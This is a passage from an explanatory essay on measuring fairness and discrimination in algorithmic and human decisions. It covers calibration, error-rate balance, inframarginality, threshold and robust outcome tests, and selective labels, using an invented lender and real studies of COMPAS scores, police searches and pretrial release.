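With an error of 1%, *f* is about 0.105. The lender's base rates differ by 0.20, which is more than *f*, so the scores of applicants who would repay must average at least 0.895. With an error of 5%, *f* is about 0.32, which is more than 0.20, so the theorem doesn't rule anything out for this lender.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a simpler bound. The difference in base rates times the average distance between score and outcome in a group is at most a weighted sum of the departures from calibration and balance, where the weights depend on the base rate. Groups with similar base rates can therefore come close to meeting every condition even when the score is mediocre.

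*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that in yes-or-no decisions too, many models can satisfy several supposedly incompatible measures if the requirements are relaxed slightly. Suppose the invented lender approved 60 more people from group B, of whom 20 would repay. Group B's true positive rate would then be 80%, its false positive rate 20% and its precision 86%, each within about 10 points of group A's.

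The extra approvals under that compromise would leave 40 more people in group B with debts they could not repay. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the approvals would also reduce the lender's profit by nearly a fifth. Someone still has to decide whether a gap of 10 points is small enough. The theorems show how much conflict is unavoidable, and for many pairs of groups it is less than the word "impossibility" suggests.

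### One cut-off, unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. To see why, suppose the invented lender sorts applicants into three levels by their true chance of repaying and approves everyone whose chance is at least 80%.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
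| 92% | 750 | 500 | Approve |
| 60% | 150 | 100 | Refuse |
| 20% | 100 | 400 | Refuse |

These numbers reproduce the lender's results exactly, including the unequal error rates. Yet any two applicants with the same chance of repaying get the same answer. The error rates differ only because the groups are spread differently across the three levels.

Error rates can fail to reveal a double standard, a problem economists call infra-marginality. A double standard shows up among applicants close to the cut-off, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it. Two groups could therefore have the same error rates even if they were held to different cut-offs.

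Forcing the rates to be equal can also do harm. In the Broward data, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a cut-off of 25% risk. The least harmful way overall to equalise false positive rates would then be to use cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. They assign the 17% to black defendants, but this must be a slip, because they go on to say that white defendants would face the overly strict cut-off. Courts would detain some white defendants who posed less risk than some of the black defendants they released. If most victims of violence live in the same community as the offender, black communities would suffer much of the harm from those releases.

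A court could also equalise the false positive rates by making its predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of black defendants by grouping low-risk people with high-risk people and giving everyone in a group its average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the scores for black defendants were barely better than random, so it was largely chance which of them were detained.

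A group's false positive rate can fall even when its treatment gets worse. Suppose police begin arresting many more black people for minor drug offences, and the courts release them before trial because they pose little risk of violence. These arrests increase the number of defendants who do not reoffend but not the number wrongly detained, so the false positive rate for black defendants falls.

A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues mention the bill in a later version of the paper and add that the spirit of their critique also applies to rules that require only approximate equality.

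Calibration doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. The invented lender could ignore everything it knows about group B's 1,000 applicants and give them all a score of 0.60. That score is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of them would repay, but with a cut-off of 0.80 the lender would refuse every one. Redlining works similarly. A bank that scores people only by neighbourhood can have calibrated scores and still turn away reliable borrowers in poorer areas.

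Checking calibration can still expose a fault. Among Broward defendants with a COMPAS score of 7, more than 60% of the men reoffended, but fewer than half of the women did. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who treated men and women with the same score alike would be too harsh on women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

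### The claim of people who bear the errors

None of this helps the 140 creditworthy people in group B whom the lender refused. Chouldechova quantifies this kind of burden. If a higher-risk label brings a longer penalty, the average difference between groups among people who would not reoffend is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added 12 months, Broward's rates of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants would mean that black defendants who would not have reoffended served about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. The gap in false positive rates also persisted among defendants with few earlier offences.

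Kleinberg and colleagues give a moral reason for the balance conditions. If people who will not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in the other, those in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to deserve the difference. A court cannot act on this directly, because it does not know in advance who will reoffend. It can only treat people alike on the evidence it has, by applying a single cut-off to everyone.

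I think both arguments succeed, but they support different conclusions. Unequal error rates show which group's members are misjudged more often, even under a single cut-off, but they do not prove that a lender or court applied a double standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a mistake may harm some groups more than others, which could justify different cut-offs. Their case for a single cut-off also assumes accurate estimates of risk, which are hard to get when the recorded outcome is faulty.

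Better information can sometimes reduce the burden without changing the cut-off. In the three-level example, 80 people from group B and 20 from group A would repay despite being in the lowest level. If the lender found records that identified them, such as regular rent payments, it could approve them. The true positive rates would become 89% for group A and 90% for group B, and precision would rise slightly in both. The false positive rates would stay at 30% and 10%.

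### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Invented lender, A and B | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does each group get a loan? | Selection rate | 75% and 50% | None |
| How often do approved applicants repay? | Precision | 92% and 92% | Approved applicants |
| Does the same score mean the same chance of repaying? | Calibration | Needs the scores | Applicants at every score |
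| How often does the lender refuse people who would repay? | False negative rate | 14% and 23% | All applicants |
| How often does it approve people who would not repay? | False positive rate | 30% and 10% | All applicants |
| How many refused applicants would have repaid? | Share of refusals that are mistakes | 44% and 28% | Refused applicants |
| Did the lender apply the same standard to both groups? | None of these alone | Unknown | Evidence about applicants near the cut-off |

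An auditor should choose the measure according to the harm at issue. If the complaint is that courts detain people who pose no danger, the false positive rate is the relevant measure. If a high score brings help instead of punishment, the false negative rate matters more, because it is the share of people needing help who did not get it. Chouldechova gives the example of a risk score that American federal courts use to direct support to people under supervision.

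Every rate in the table also counts each mistake equally. Mitchell and colleagues point out that refusing someone a loan for education may harm them far more than refusing a similar loan for a holiday home. If group B's mistaken refusals were mostly for education and group A's were mostly for holiday homes, equal false negative rates would hide a serious difference in harm. The auditor may therefore need to calculate the rates separately for each type of loan.

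An audit report should include the counts behind whichever measure the auditor prefers. Because ProPublica published its counts and data, Northpointe could calculate a different rate and Barenstein could find the mistake.

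## Telling a double standard from a difference between applicants

The three-level version of the invented lender applied one cut-off of 80% to everyone. A lender with a double standard could have produced the same totals. In the version below, the lender approves A applicants with an 80% chance of repaying but refuses B applicants with the same chance.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
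|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600, approved | none |
| 92% | none | 500, approved |
| 80% | 150, approved | 100, refused |
| 44% | 250, refused | none |
| 15% | none | 400, refused |

These figures reproduce all eight numbers in the original tables, so we cannot tell from the totals whether the lender applies a stricter standard to group B or group B has more risky applicants. Researchers have devised several tests to distinguish the two explanations, but each needs either more data or an assumption about the applicants.

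### Adjusting for too little

In a benchmark test, the auditor enters group membership into a regression along with other recorded traits, such as income and debts. The regression estimates how much each trait raises or lowers the chance of approval when the others stay the same. The estimate for group membership is the gap in the chance of approval between applicants whose other recorded traits are similar.

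That gap is misleading if the lender used information the auditor does not have. For example, the lender might approve everyone with a clean payment history and refuse everyone else, while the auditor's file records income but not payment history.

| | Approved in A | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 500 of 600 (83%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
| Low income | 250 of 400 (63%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |

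After adjusting for income, the auditor still finds a gap of about 20 percentage points because of omitted-variable bias, although the lender applied the same rule to everybody. Omitted-variable bias can also hide a double standard. If B applicants had better payment histories than A applicants with the same income, a lender could demand more of B applicants and still approve both groups at the same rate.

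Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, say that omitted-variable bias is the norm, because analysts can rarely measure everything that went into a decision. Adding every available field to the regression to fix this causes the opposite problem, included-variable bias.

### Adjusting for too much

In another variation, the lender approves 85% of applicants from the east of a city and 35% of those from the west, whatever their group. If 800 of the A applicants and 300 of the B applicants live in the east, the lender again approves 750 A applicants and 500 B applicants. A regression that includes the district will show no difference between the groups, because both have the same approval rate within each district.

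Now suppose that people in the west repay as often as people in the east with similar finances. The district rule then denies group B many loans for no business reason, and adjusting for district hides the whole 25-point gap, a problem called included-variable bias. Jung and colleagues point out that a regression that controlled for neighbourhood would have shown no bias by lenders who practised redlining, because those lenders used neighbourhood to keep out minority borrowers.

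The Duke Power Company, the employer in *Griggs*, required a high school diploma for promotion. The legal scholar Ian Ayres observed that controlling for diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap, even though the diploma requirement was what the court had to judge. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues work through a simplified version in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Suppose 70% of white employees and 30% of black employees have diplomas, and the company promotes half of the diploma holders, favouring the more experienced. It then promotes 35% of white employees and 15% of black employees. If experience is the same in both groups, adjusting for experience alone leaves the gap at 20 points, while also adjusting for diplomas reduces it to zero.

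An auditor cannot tell from a field's name whether to include it. If people in the west really did repay less often than similar people in the east, leaving out the district would bring back omitted-variable bias. Ayres proposed including doubtful fields but capping their weight in the regression. Jung and colleagues reply that any particular cap is hard to defend.

### Comparing people with the same risk

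Their own remedy, risk-adjusted regression, lets the outcomes determine how much each field should count. It has three steps.

1. Use every available field, including group membership, to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying.
2. Compare approval rates between groups among applicants with the same estimated chance.
3. Check how far the result could change if the lender knew something relevant that the file does not contain.

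The district now matters only as far as it predicts repayment. The first step includes group membership because leaving it out can distort the estimates. A model of reoffending that ignored sex, for example, would overstate women's risk, as the Broward County scores showed.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk people they have stopped, by patting down their clothing, if they think the person has a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The researchers expressed the gaps as ratios of odds, where the odds are the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk. The odds were 44/56, or 0.79, for white people and 57/43, or 1.33, for black people, which is 1.7 times as high.

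| What the comparison adjusts for | Black people's odds, relative to white people's | Hispanic people's odds, relative to white people's |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Every recorded circumstance | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated chance and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The ordinary regression makes the disparity look small because it controls for every reason the officers recorded, including "furtive movements", which correlated with race but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. Adjusting for risk makes the disparity larger than with no adjustment, because the white people police stopped were more likely to be armed. The model estimated that 2.7% of them carried weapons, compared with 1.5% of the black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people stopped.

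For the third step, the researchers imagined an unrecorded clue that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Even a clue that strong could not fully account for the disparities. In the later version of their method, the analyst sets a limit on how far off the risk estimates might be on average, then calculates the largest and smallest disparities that fit both that limit and the known outcomes.

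The method assumes that risk is the only legitimate reason for the decision. If the police had a good reason to frisk low-risk people near schools, for instance, the analyst would have to adjust for that separately, which could reintroduce included-variable bias. The method also requires data on each person, and the analyst has to use people whose outcomes were observed to estimate the risk of those whose outcomes were not.

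A single figure can also hide differences across risk levels. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk black people, but the order reversed at high risk. Which of the two groups fared worse overall therefore depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels. Officers frisked both groups more often than white people at every risk level.

### Comparing how decisions turn out

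Becker's outcome test, which compares repayment rates, needs no information about individual applicants beyond their group. The invented lender's rates are equal, so the test detects no double standard, but it would also miss the lender's clear double standard in the version at the start of this section.

The outcome test can also indicate a double standard where none exists. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, describe a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, and in the other 64% do. Under the outcome test, the bank would appear to have held the group with the 71% rate to a higher standard, although both groups faced the same threshold.

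The cause is inframarginality, which also affects error rates. A repayment rate averages over everyone above the threshold. In an example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the bank requires at least a 90% chance from everyone. White borrowers then repay 95% of the time and black borrowers 99%. The bank looks biased against black applicants only because the black applicants it approves are slightly safer than the white applicants it approves.

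An auditor could avoid the problem by looking only at people near the threshold. This is difficult with human decision-makers because nobody records how risky each applicant seemed to them. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, some economists have studied people near the threshold by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

### Estimating a hidden threshold

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) tried to estimate the thresholds themselves in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Their threshold test assumes that a police officer who stops a car judges the driver's chance of carrying contraband, such as drugs or weapons, and searches if that chance is above a threshold. Because a search is a burden, a lower threshold is worse for a group, unlike in lending, where a higher threshold is worse.

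Different search thresholds can produce the same data. Suppose police search 71% of one group's drivers and find contraband in 39% of the searches, while for another group the figures are 64% and 44%. Simoiu and colleagues show that these figures fit thresholds of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second, which would mean the police discriminate against the first group. If the second group's drivers vary more in risk, the figures also fit thresholds of 30% and 25%, which would mean the police discriminate against the second group.

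The threshold test avoids this problem by pooling data from many police departments. For each racial group in each department, the data give the search rate and the share of searches that succeed. The model has to estimate three numbers for each of these pairs: the threshold, the average risk and how much the risk varies. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 800 observed numbers and 1,200 unknown ones.

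The researchers therefore assumed that average risk and the variation in risk are each the sum of a race term and a department term on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the number of unknowns to 606. They also assumed that risk within each group follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A Bayesian model then estimates all the unknowns together, so the estimates for departments with few stops also draw on data from other departments.

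They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

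Police appear to have searched black and Hispanic drivers on much weaker evidence than white drivers. Searches of Asian drivers succeeded less often than searches of white drivers, which would suggest discrimination under the outcome test alone, but the estimated thresholds for the two groups are close.

The tests disagree most sharply in Raleigh. Police there searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The outcome test implies discrimination against white drivers, while the threshold test estimates search thresholds of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think the threshold test is right, partly because bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research. That argument is weak, since an audit should be able to contradict expectations. Their better evidence is that stops of black drivers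 were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches succeed about half the time, so they would raise the success rate for black drivers even if the threshold stayed the same.

The researchers tested the model by replacing race with the day of the week, and it showed almost no differences, as it should. When they counted only searches that required probable cause, a stricter legal standard of evidence, the thresholds were 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for black drivers. They could not check whether officers suspected more serious offences when searching black and Hispanic drivers, which might justify a lower threshold.

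The result still depends on the assumed form of the model. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, replaced the beta distribution with another family of curves and refitted the model to 2.7 million New York pedestrian stops. The new thresholds had a correlation of 0.95 with the old ones. This agreement is reassuring, but the new curves can closely imitate many beta distributions, and the refitted model kept the assumption that race and location have separate effects. Goel, who helped devise the test, later wrote with Gaebler that it is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine its estimates.

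### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test uses only the two rates that the simpler tests use. In lending, the test indicates that a lender holds a group to a higher standard if the lender approves that group less often and the group's borrowers repay more often. If only one of these is true, the test is inconclusive.

In two variations on the invented example, the lender still approves 750 people from group A, of whom 92% repay, and 500 from group B, but B's repayment rate changes.

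| Share of B's borrowers who repay | Approval rates suggest | Repayment rates suggest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | A higher bar for B | A higher bar for B | A higher bar for B |
| 92% (original figures) | A higher bar for B | No difference | None |
| 88% | A higher bar for B | A higher bar for A | None |

At 88%, the lender might use the same cut-off for both groups and have riskier applicants in group B. It might also use a slightly higher cut-off for B, or a lower one. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, so "no verdict" does not show that the lender applies the same standard to both groups.

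The auditor should also check that neither gap is due to chance. In *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel suggest testing each gap separately and relying on the weaker result. At group B's repayment rate of 96%, the repayment gap is 3.0 standard errors, which is strong evidence. At 94%, it would be only 1.4, so the auditor should not report a double standard.

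#### Why agreement counts as proof

The guarantee requires the monotone likelihood ratio property. Suppose we line up all the applicants from the lowest chance of repaying to the highest. The property holds if group B's share of the applicants at each point in the line only falls, or only rises, as we move up. In symbols, Pr(group B | chance of repaying = *r*) must be a monotonic function of *r*. Equivalently, the ratio of the two groups' densities at *r* must be monotonic in *r*.

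If the condition holds, the group with the higher base rate has at least as large a share of its members above any shared cut-off as the other group, and those members repay at least as often on average as the other group's members above the cut-off.

The proof shows that if the lender does not set a higher bar for group B, the two tests cannot both indicate that it does.

- **If B has the higher base rate,** at least as many of its members as of A's would be above A's cut-off. B's own cut-off is the same or lower, which can only add approvals. The lender therefore approves B at least as often as A, and the approval rates do not point to a higher bar for B.
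- **If B has the lower base rate,** its members above A's cut-off repay no more often than A's do. A lower cut-off for B would only bring in riskier borrowers. B's repayment rate is therefore no higher than A's, and the repayment rates do not point to a higher bar for B.

One of the two tests is always right about B, although the auditor does not know which. So if both tests indicate a higher bar, the bar must be higher. The supplement extends the result to decision-makers who do not follow a strict cut-off, as long as they respond to risk similarly for both groups.

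#### When the condition fails

Gaebler and Goel also describe a bank that would fail the test despite holding both groups to the same standard. It lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, which is 50% of one group and 38% of the other. Among those who get loans, 62% of the first group and 67% of the second repay. The second group is approved less often and repays more often, so the test wrongly indicates a double standard.

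The condition fails here because the second group's applicants are more spread out in risk. They make up a large share of the very risky and very safe applicants, but a smaller share of those in between. This can happen when the bank has better information about one group than the other.

To see how common such cases are, the researchers estimated risks in four datasets: applications to an online lender, COMPAS scores, New York police stops and law school admissions. The condition held approximately in all four, though never exactly. They then simulated decisions with many pairs of thresholds. When the robust test was conclusive, it nearly always identified the group that the thresholds disadvantaged, while the ordinary outcome test often pointed to the group they favoured.

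This evidence is useful but indirect. The lending data, for example, included repayment outcomes only for people who received loans, and the researchers had to estimate race from names and addresses. The simulations also showed that the test is often inconclusive when base rates are far apart, as they were in the law school data. In those cases it can detect only a severe double standard.

#### Police searches in California

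Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. For searches, the test points to discrimination when officers search a group more often *and* those searches turn up contraband less often. It indicated discrimination against black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the other cases. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to black people.

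The researchers could not check the condition in California, because officers recorded many details only when they carried out a search. They relied instead on the fact that it held approximately in the New York data. The finding also covers only the decision to search. Stopping some groups on weaker grounds would be a separate disparity. The count of 33 agencies does not measure how large the double standard was at any of them.

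### When the auditor knows the cut-off

Most of these tests come from studies of police officers and loan officers, whose thresholds nobody can see. But an auditor of an automated decision system may be able to read the threshold in the system's settings. The best test depends on what other information the auditor has.

| What the auditor has | Most suitable test |
|---|---|
| Approval and repayment rates for each group | Robust outcome test |
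| The same rates from many branches or departments | Threshold test, with checks on the model |
| Rows with applicants' details and outcomes, but no scores | Risk-adjusted regression |
| Rows with scores and outcomes, and the cut-off | Calibration, especially near the cut-off |

The ordinary regression is especially unsuitable for software. If a model does not use group membership, its decisions depend only on its other inputs, so a regression that adjusts correctly for all of those inputs will find no difference between groups, even if the model refuses everyone from the west of the city. Jung and colleagues showed this with artificial police stops in which the decision to frisk ignored race. The ordinary regression found almost no disparity, although black people had 1.6 times, and Hispanic people 1.7 times, the odds of being frisked of white people of equal risk.

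If the settings contain a different cut-off for each group, the auditor needs no statistics to find a double standard. If they contain only one, the auditor still has to check what a score means in each group. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that miscalibrated scores are equivalent to inappropriate thresholds. Suppose the lender's model understates everyone in group B's chance of repaying by 8 percentage points, perhaps because it was trained mostly on data from group A. An applicant from group B then needs a true chance of 88% to score 0.80, while an applicant from group A needs only 80%. This may be unintentional, but it affects group B just as a higher cut-off would.

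The auditor can look for a double standard among approved applicants whose scores are just above the cut-off. If 82% of those from A repay and 90% of those from B do, the lender is in effect holding B to a higher standard. Because everyone in this comparison is near the cut-off, inframarginality is much less of a problem than in an ordinary outcome test. The drawback is that few borrowers score this close to it. With 40 borrowers from each group, a gap of 8 points is only about one standard error, and the auditor would need around 145 from each for it to be statistically significant.

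The robust outcome test is still a useful check on a lender that reports using one cut-off but releases only totals. If B's borrowers repaid at 96% and A's at 92%, the likely explanations would be that the scores understate B applicants' chances of repaying or that loan officers turn down B applicants the software has approved. The auditor would then have reason to ask for the scores and the officers' decisions.

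A single cut-off on calibrated scores can still disadvantage a group if the scores are less precise for that group, as when the lender gave everyone in group B a score of 0.60. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the effect depends on where the group's average lies relative to the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.50, the lender would approve everyone in group B, including the 400 who would not repay. An auditor can detect imprecise scores by fitting a new model with all the information the lender held and counting how many refused B applicants would then score above the cut-off.

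The lender may also set the cut-off higher than its costs justify. It then rejects profitable applicants from both groups, and more of them from whichever group has more members just below the cut-off.

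## Dealing with outcomes that were never observed

The robust outcome test requires repayment results only for people who received loans. Calculating error rates requires outcomes for everyone, but selective labels leave some outcomes unobserved, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay and a detained defendant cannot miss a court date.

A true positive rate calculated without the refused applicants is meaningless, because everyone left in the calculation was approved. The rate is 100% for both groups, however many creditworthy people from group B the lender turned away. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that the gap in true positive rates between groups is always zero among accepted people, and show that gaps in base rates and accuracy can be absent among accepted people but exist in the whole population.

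### How far the missing outcomes could move the rates

The simplest remedy is to calculate the lowest and highest possible true positive rates without assuming anything about the refused applicants. If *x* of a group's refused applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is 690/(690 + *x*) for group A, with *x* between 0 and 250, and 460/(460 + *x*) for group B, with *x* between 0 and 500.

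| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate if every refused applicant would repay | 690/940 = 73% | 460/960 = 48% |
| True positive rate if none would | 100% | 100% |
| Actual true positive rate | 86% | 77% |
| False positive rate if none would repay | 60/310 = 19% | 40/540 = 7% |
| False positive rate if every refused applicant would | 100% | 100% |
| Actual false positive rate | 30% | 10% |

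The gap in true positive rates could therefore be anything from 52 points in A's favour to 27 points in B's favour. More applicants would not narrow this range, because it comes from missing outcomes rather than chance. Assuming that refused applicants repay no more often than approved ones would hardly help, because it raises the lower limits on the true positive rates only to 75% for A and 50% for B.

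Some conclusions hold whatever the missing outcomes are. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates. It gives a test for whether the existing rule could be among the best available under some possible set of missing outcomes. If the rule fails, the paper constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and has no larger gap under every possible set.

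For example, suppose the lender approved everyone with a certain kind of recent debt, 30 people from A and 20 from B, and 22 of those from A and 15 of those from B failed to repay. Refusing everyone with such debt would make the lender's decisions more accurate for both groups and narrow the approval gap from 25 points to 24. Showing this requires no information about the 750 applicants the lender refused. Such a result could help a claimant who must identify a less discriminatory alternative, although the gap narrows here only because the lender refuses more people.

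### Filling in outcomes from similar applicants

Lenders have long estimated whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans, a practice known as reject inference. One common method finds approved applicants with similar records and assumes that the refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate.

| Payment history | Approved | Repaid | Refused | Estimated number who would repay |
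|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 475 | 456 (96%) | 75 | 72 |
| Poor | 25 | 4 (16%) | 425 | 68 |

The estimates add up to 140, the true number, so the auditor would get the correct true positive rate of 77%. But in the second row, 25 borrowers represent 425 people. The 95% confidence interval for their repayment rate runs from about 6% to 35%, so the true positive rate could be anywhere from 68% to 82%.

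The method also requires the file to contain everything relevant that the lender knew. Statisticians call the outcomes "missing at random" when this condition holds, as *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) explains. If loan officers chose those 25 people because each had a reliable guarantor, and the file does not mention guarantors, the other 425 are probably less likely to repay. If only 5% of them would repay, the true positive rate is 83%, and the auditor's estimate of 77% makes the lender look harsher than it is. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who overrule a good score because of a court judgment that the model does not include.

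The lender must also have approved at least some applicants of every kind it refused, a requirement called overlap. Software with a fixed cut-off often meets the first requirement, since it uses only what is in the file, but it fails this one because it never approves anyone below the cut-off. Human loan officers are more likely to provide overlap, but they also know things that the file leaves out.

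Equal errors in the two groups can still distort the measured disparity if the lender refuses the groups at different rates. Suppose a model overstates the repayment rate of refused applicants by 10 points in each group. The lender refuses 25% of A and 50% of B, so A's estimated base rate is 2.5 points too high and B's is 5 points too high. The estimated gap in base rates is then 17.5 points, while the true gap is 20. Valdrighi and colleagues derive this relationship and warn that a system trained to reduce the estimated disparity may exploit such errors without reducing the real one.

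An auditor who doubts that refused and approved applicants are alike can assume a limit on how much they differ. In the payment-history example, the auditor might assume that refused applicants default up to 10% more often than approved ones with the same history. The default rate among refused applicants with a poor history could then be as high as 92.4% instead of 84%, and group B's true positive rate would be between 77% and 82%.

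Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, applied this approach to personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They compared a credit score's mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) for applicants with incomes above and below the median. Assuming that unfunded applications were as likely to default within five months as funded ones with the same recorded details, the error was 0.169 for the poorer half and 0.136 for the richer half. To dismiss this gap, someone would have to argue that unfunded applications were at least 1.69 times as likely to default in that period as similar funded ones.

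This "breakdown" level gives critics and defenders a specific number to argue about. Whether 1.69 is implausibly high depends on how much the bank knew beyond what was in the file. The choice of measure matters too, since the score ranked applicants about equally well in both income groups even before the researchers allowed for hidden differences.

### Approving or inspecting people at random

A lender can replace these assumptions with data by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If the invented lender did this for 100 refused applicants from each group, about 44 from A and 28 from B would repay. The 95% confidence intervals for the true positive rates would be roughly 84% to 89% for A and 71% to 82% for B, enough to show that the lender refuses a larger share of creditworthy applicants from B than from A.

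The experiment would be expensive. Of the 200 borrowers, 128 would default and 72 would repay. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender would have a net loss equal to the earnings on 440 repaid loans. Its ordinary lending across all 2,000 applicants earns the equivalent of 750. A lender a hundred times larger could run the same experiment for less than 1% of its profit, because precision depends mainly on the sample size and it would still need only about 200 borrowers. It could also give safer applicants a higher chance of approval, provided it records each person's chance. An approved applicant who had a 1-in-20 chance then counts as 20 people in the calculation.

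Lending would also harm the 128 people who could not repay, though the lender could limit the harm by offering smaller loans. But repaying a small loan may not show whether someone would have repaid a large one.

Loans approved at random have shown how misleading data on normally approved applicants can be. Kozodoi and colleagues used a sample of such loans from Monedo, a lender that normally accepted 20–40% of applicants, to check several ways of predicting how a scoring model would perform on all applicants. Predictions that ignored refused applicants were typically off by 3.6 percentage points for the default rate among the people a model would accept. The error fell to 1.3 points when the researchers gave each refused applicant a probability of default, drew outcomes from those probabilities many times and averaged the results.

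Training models on estimated outcomes helped less. The best method reduced the default rate among accepted applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%, while treating every refused applicant as a defaulter raised it to 31.4%.

These results concern overall accuracy, and a method that predicts total defaults well can still be wrong about one group. Taking the probabilities from the score under audit is especially risky. If the lender's score understates the repayment chances of refused B applicants by 8 percentage points, the auditor would estimate that 100 of them are creditworthy instead of 140, and would overstate B's true positive rate at 82%.

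In tax and welfare enforcement, outcomes are missing for people who received the favourable decision, because an office usually learns whether someone broke the rules only if it investigates. The office therefore needs to inspect some people who look innocent, chosen at random. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) studies how the US Internal Revenue Service selects tax returns for audit. The agency wants to find unpaid tax, estimate how much tax people underreport overall, and avoid burdening honest taxpayers. Random inspections improve the estimate but usually find less unpaid tax than inspections of the most suspicious returns.

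### What 268 New York judges revealed

In New York City, defendants arrested at the same place and time got different judges more or less by chance, and some judges released far more people than others. Courts can hardly release defendants at random, but this came close. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used this variation to test an algorithm on 595,186 cases from November 2008 to November 2013, decided by 268 judges.

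The researchers built the algorithm themselves, and the courts did not use it. They trained it on released defendants to predict pretrial misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. (Whether an arrest is a good measure of crime is a separate question.) The algorithm used the current charge and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or sex. It recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges released.

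Their measure of discrimination compares defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning whether they would commit misconduct if released. It takes the white–Black gap in recommended release rates among people who would commit misconduct and the gap among people who would not, then averages the two according to how common each kind of defendant is:

Δ = (gap among those who would not) × (1 − *m*) + (gap among those who would) × *m*

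Here *m* is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct. The recommendations are available for everyone, so only four quantities are missing, two for each race.

| Estimated share of all defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct *and* the algorithm recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |

Dividing the second row by the first shows that the algorithm would release 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and 49% of the Black ones. For defendants who would not commit misconduct, the release rate is each race's overall recommended release rate minus the second row, divided by the share of that race who would not commit misconduct. This is about 85% for white defendants and 83% for Black defendants. Since *m* is about 39%, the weighted average of the two gaps is about 8 points.

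#### Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone

To estimate the four quantities, Arnold and colleagues imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everybody. Because defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, this judge's defendants would resemble those of other judges, and their outcomes would show the misconduct rate for all defendants.

No judge releases every defendant, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. For example, if the misconduct rate is 30% among defendants released by judges who release 70%, and 36% among those released by judges who release 85%, a straight line through these points reaches 42% at a release rate of 100%. They did this separately for each race, then repeated it for the share of released defendants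 who both committed misconduct and had been recommended for release.

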